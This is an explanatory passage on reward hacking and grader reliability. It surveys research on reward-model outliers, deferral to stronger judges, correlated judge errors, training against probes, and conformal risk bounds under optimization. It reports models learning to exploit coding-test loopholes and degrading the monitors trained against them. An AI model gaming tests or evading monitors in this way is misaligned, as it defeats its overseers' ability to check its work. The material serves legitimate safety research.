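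An audit covers only the period its sample came from, so the operator has to repeat it, especially after changing the grader, its prompt or its settings. Repeating audits also makes it more likely that at least one will mislead by chance. If the true error rate stayed at 1% all year, about two or three of 52 weekly audits of 300 cases would find no errors.

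## When outputs are optimized against the grader

Optimizing outputs against a grader favours answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A developer might have a model write 50 answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, answers with mistakenly high scores become more common among the outputs people use. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets high scores by exploiting such mistakes instead of doing what its developers wanted. Optimization therefore differs from a change such as customers starting to write in Spanish, which doesn't happen because the grader is bad at Spanish.

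An error flag on the grader goes off when the error score is above a cut-off. How accurate the flag remains when outputs are optimized against the grader depends on what the optimization responds to and which model's hidden states the flag uses.

| The optimization responds to | The flag reads | The optimization can change the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | A separate, frozen grader | Only by submitting different text |
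| The verdict and the flag | A separate, frozen grader | Only by submitting different text, but it now favours text that the flag misses |
| A probe's score | The model in training | By changing the text or the model's own weights |

A frozen grader's weights don't change, so the same text produces the same hidden state, apart from small numerical differences. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, the same text can produce a different hidden state after every update. Results from that setting, good or bad, therefore don't carry over directly to a frozen grader.

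### Fifty tries

Suppose a bad answer passes the grader 5% of the time, and the flag catches 60% of those passes. On a single try, a bad answer has a 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% chance of getting past both. If a model submits 50 bad answers, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Without the flag, the risk over 50 tries would be 92%. The flag cuts the risk of a single try by 60%, but it cuts the risk over 50 tries by less than a third. To keep the 50-try risk below 5%, the flag would have to catch about 98% of the incorrect passes.

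The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. If 50 answers share one misconception, the grader may accept all of them or none. In the extreme case, the grader accepts every bad answer on 2% of problems and none on the rest, so the risk on a random problem stays at 2% regardless of the number of tries. A search that learns from its failures can push the risk above 64%, because it doesn't keep submitting what the grader has already rejected.

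The effect of human review depends on what the reviewer does after finding a bad answer. Over 50 tries, an average of 2.5 bad answers pass the grader, and the flag sends 1.5 of them to the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects those answers and the model keeps trying, the risk is still 64%. If the reviewer stops the search at the first bad answer, to repair the grader or look into the cause, the risk falls to 37%. This is the 92% chance that at least one bad answer passes the grader, multiplied by the 40% chance that the flag misses the first one.

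Reviewers' mistakes raise the risk. If they approve a fifth of the bad answers they see, the chance that a bad answer gets through is 2.6% on one try and 73% over 50 tries.

### Outliers in a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model. They add a compressed layer and train it to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They then record this layer's vectors for answers written before reinforcement learning, and measure how far the vector s of a new answer lies from them:

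distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the earlier vectors and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance. A deviation of 1 counts as 10 along a direction where ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. The hacked answers lay much further out than the other answers from the same trained models. The share of extreme outliers was low early in training and rose sharply later, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

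However, the distance isn't a probability of error. It can be large for an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind and small for a wrong answer that resembles ordinary ones. The method also depends on the special layer, since outliers in a standard reward model didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance during training, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Their baseline was training on a standard reward model plus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For Qwen2.5-7B on a harmlessness dataset, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the new reward model alone in 29.7% of comparisons and the baseline in 37.8%. Adding the distance penalty raised the win rate to 33.9% and lowered the loss rate to 27.1%.

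This training penalized outliers directly, so the fact that few remained is weak evidence that it reduced hacking. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence, though they would miss any hacking that GPT-4 doesn't detect.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Instead of penalizing uncertain cases, a developer can pay for a better verdict on them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a reward model on Llama 3.1 8B that compares two answers. It takes the hidden state at the last token and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is:

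u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

Here φ is a transformed version of the hidden state, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is large in directions that the 6,766 training pairs covered poorly. For pairs similar to the training data, u is close to 1. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, makes the comparison instead. Xu and colleagues designed u to measure uncertainty from limited training data rather than from real disagreement among people, which a stronger judge can't settle.

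The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain pairs and when it judged the same number of random pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
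| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer per pair on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave similar accuracy in less time. On RewardBench, sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending it a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

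Xu and colleagues then used the combined grader to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model's win rate rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% with the reward model alone. The win rate reached 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, and 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged about as many chosen at random. Differences this small could be noise, and on MT-Bench one of the versions that sent random comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 tied for the best score.

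As with deferral to people, the reward model's confident mistakes never reach the stronger judge. Optimization can make these mistakes more common, although one pass through 20,000 prompts may be too little training for the effect to appear.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

Several existing methods train a group of reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these methods from one formula:

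effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

E averages over the plausible rewards r for an answer, such as the scores from several reward models. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but is penalized for doing so. β sets the size of that penalty, so a small β makes the result more cautious.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

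| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score, 0, as β shrinks. The last column shows a common approximation that is exact when the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution. At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below any reward model's score.

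The paper is purely theoretical, and it shows what each rule assumes but not which rule trains the best model. The penalty helps only if the variance reflects how wrong the reward might be, and an estimate of that variance from five reward models is typically off by about 71%.

### Errors that judges share

If all ten reward models wrongly give an answer a score of 2, the variance is zero and so is the penalty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect such an error. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrated it. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a test result or a human label.

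Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between judges. For J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. As the correlation rises, averaging helps less, but the judges also disagree less, which makes them look more reliable as a group.

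Afrin and Shihab also limit how much a search can exploit the remaining error. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, and the error in the averaged score has variance v. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With v = 1, the limit is 2.1 for 10 answers, 2.8 for 50 and 3.7 for 1,000. It keeps growing with more search, but slowly. The result can cover a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided that the judges' errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has already seen. Training that keeps adapting to the judges can break that condition.

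To test real judges, Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems, but ranking solutions by the average score of five judges put a correct one first for only 10%. Using all five judges still led to correct choices 2.8 percentage points more often than using single judges, and it reduced the overstatement.

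They also tried to certify a limit on the error using 80 labelled pairs of solutions. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight enough one would take around 100,000 pairs.

A model trained against one judge can learn to exploit weaknesses that other judges share. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding tasks with a loophole in the tests, and penalized it whenever a larger Qwen3 model judged that it was reward hacking. In the three runs they examined, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so adding any of them as a second judge would have given limited protection.

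### Training with probes on the model itself

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal for the model it was built to read. This can improve the model's behaviour, but it can also make the probe unreliable. In some experiments the probe reads the model as it changes during training, and in others it reads an earlier copy. The probes detect properties such as toxicity and dishonesty, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about probes for a grader's errors.

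*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements. When one probe flags a claim as probably false, the model can keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it, and other probes score the result. During training, the probes that supply the reward read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. Training can therefore change the reward only by changing the text, as with a separate grader.

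The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. About 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from its corrections, and 35 from leaving those corrections in the text, which made later claims more accurate. *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, reports that the original model already got a 24.9% reduction from this last effect without any training. The training therefore accounts for much less than the full 58%.

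Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to choose among up to 256 corrections written by the original model. The share of successful corrections kept rising with the number of candidates, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the corrections in writing. So selecting outputs by an imperfect score doesn't always make results worse, at least at this scale.

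The probes worked about equally well on the trained model's hidden states and on the original's. Prasad and colleagues leave open whether this would still be true after more training. The same Gemini model supplied the labels for both the probes and the evaluation, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up in these results.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B in two ways. In the first, the original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and training made the least toxic reply more likely than the most toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier picked the replies. After the probe-based training, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.977, and newly trained probes reached 0.926.

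Wehner and Fritz suggest that this kind of training favors preserving what the probe detects. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored only the original model's replies, before training began, so the training never optimized against the probe's readings of the changing model.

The second method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's current score to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose to 35%, slightly below the 38% without the probe. Each experiment used one random seed and 100 test comments, so differences of a few points mean little.

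Training against a probe can work much better when the probe is refitted as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes for harmful and dishonest answers. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell much further when the probes were updated after every training step. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

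After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99), with values close to those for the original models. The main test used texts from the same source as the probes' training texts, so it is weaker evidence about whether the probes would catch new kinds of bad answers from the trained model.

The refitting needed no new labels because the researchers ran the same labelled texts through the updated model. But a probe score doesn't define a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused a harmful request outright. They often produced broken text or changed the subject, and one answered a request about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

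Wong and colleagues give the clearest warning against choosing a probe by its accuracy before training. Their probes read the model being trained, and they ran each experiment with ten random seeds. In most runs on the coding tasks, the model still learned to use the loophole despite penalties triggered by a probe or an LLM judge. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with errors assigned at random, did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Real monitors' errors have patterns that a model can learn, unlike random errors.

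The rewards show why even an imperfect monitor can work if its errors are random. A correct program earned 3 points plus 0.5 for compiling. Using the loophole earned the same 3.5 without solving the problem, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, and a model that solves about 35% of the problems honestly, the average rewards are

loophole: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

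Honest attempts earn more reward, but with a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.4 for the loophole and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Which one earns more also depends on how often the model can solve the problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to use the loophole in every run on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

Dropping flagged answers from the training data preserved the probes better than penalizing them, though in some runs the model still learned to use the loophole. In a medical chat task, Wong and colleagues combined dropping flagged answers with a lower threshold and easier problems. Reward hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and performance fell by 1.2. On a biography-writing task, similar changes reduced reward hacking by only 9 points. The biography probe had caught 68%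 of the false content in its own training data but only about 30% of the false content that emerged during the runs. A probe for verdict errors could have the same problem if its labels came from ordinary outputs, because optimization can produce mistakes that were rare in those outputs.

### Conformal bounds under feedback

Repeated tries can also break a conformal bound, even if the grader, the flag and the cut-off stay the same. Suppose a model submits one answer to each of 1,000 problems. It solves 900, and the system accepts all of those answers. The other 100 are too hard for it, so its answers are bad, and the system accepts about two of them at the 2% rate from earlier. The error rate among accepted answers is 2/902, or about 0.2%.

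If the model can instead resubmit until the system accepts an answer, up to 50 times, about 64 of the 100 hard problems end with an accepted bad answer, and the error rate rises to 64/964, or 6.6%. A 1% bound calibrated on single tries would have held before but would now be far too low. The new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because the system's decisions determine which answers are kept.

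*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), by Fannjiang and colleagues, describes a related problem in protein design. Scientists fit a model to measured proteins, then use it to propose new ones with high predicted values. The proposed proteins therefore depend on the earlier measurements, although the true relation between a protein and its properties stays the same. Training a language model against a reward model creates the same kind of dependence.

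Fannjiang et al. and later researchers correct for this by reweighting the calibration cases. *Conformal Policy Control* traces how this work moved from a single round of feedback to several rounds, where each new set of cases depends on the earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes that someone supplies the weights, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) likewise requires a quantifiable shift.

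A developer can in principle compute the weights, which are ratios of new to old probabilities, for its own language model, because both versions assign a probability to any text. But small differences multiply over a long text. If the new version makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely, the whole text becomes 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, times more likely. A few calibration cases would then outweigh all the others. If the new version writes answers that the old one would almost never have written, there may be no suitable calibration cases to reweight. Nobody knows the probabilities for text from outsiders trying to get past the grader.

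Another approach is to keep the cut-off and accept a weaker guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows that if a cut-off keeps the average loss on the old cases below α, the average loss on new cases is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With α = 5% and a distance of 0.30, the limit is 35%, and heavy optimization could raise it to nearly 100%.

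*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on controlling physical systems, adds a margin each time the controller changes. The margin depends on a bound on how much the old and new controllers can differ in behaviour. Such a bound would be hard to get for a language model, because a small change in the weights can alter a whole answer.

If the people or models submitting answers adapt to the cut-off, changing it can change the answers they submit. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies how to find the loosest cut-off that still keeps the loss under control despite this adaptation.

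If the search procedure is fixed, a simpler solution needs no weights. An operator who always picks the best of 50 answers can run the same search on a random sample of problems, have people label only the final choices, and calibrate on those. The labeled choices are then exchangeable with future ones because both come from the same procedure. The bound no longer applies once the model, the grader or the number of tries changes, so a developer who keeps training would need new labels for each version the bound should cover.
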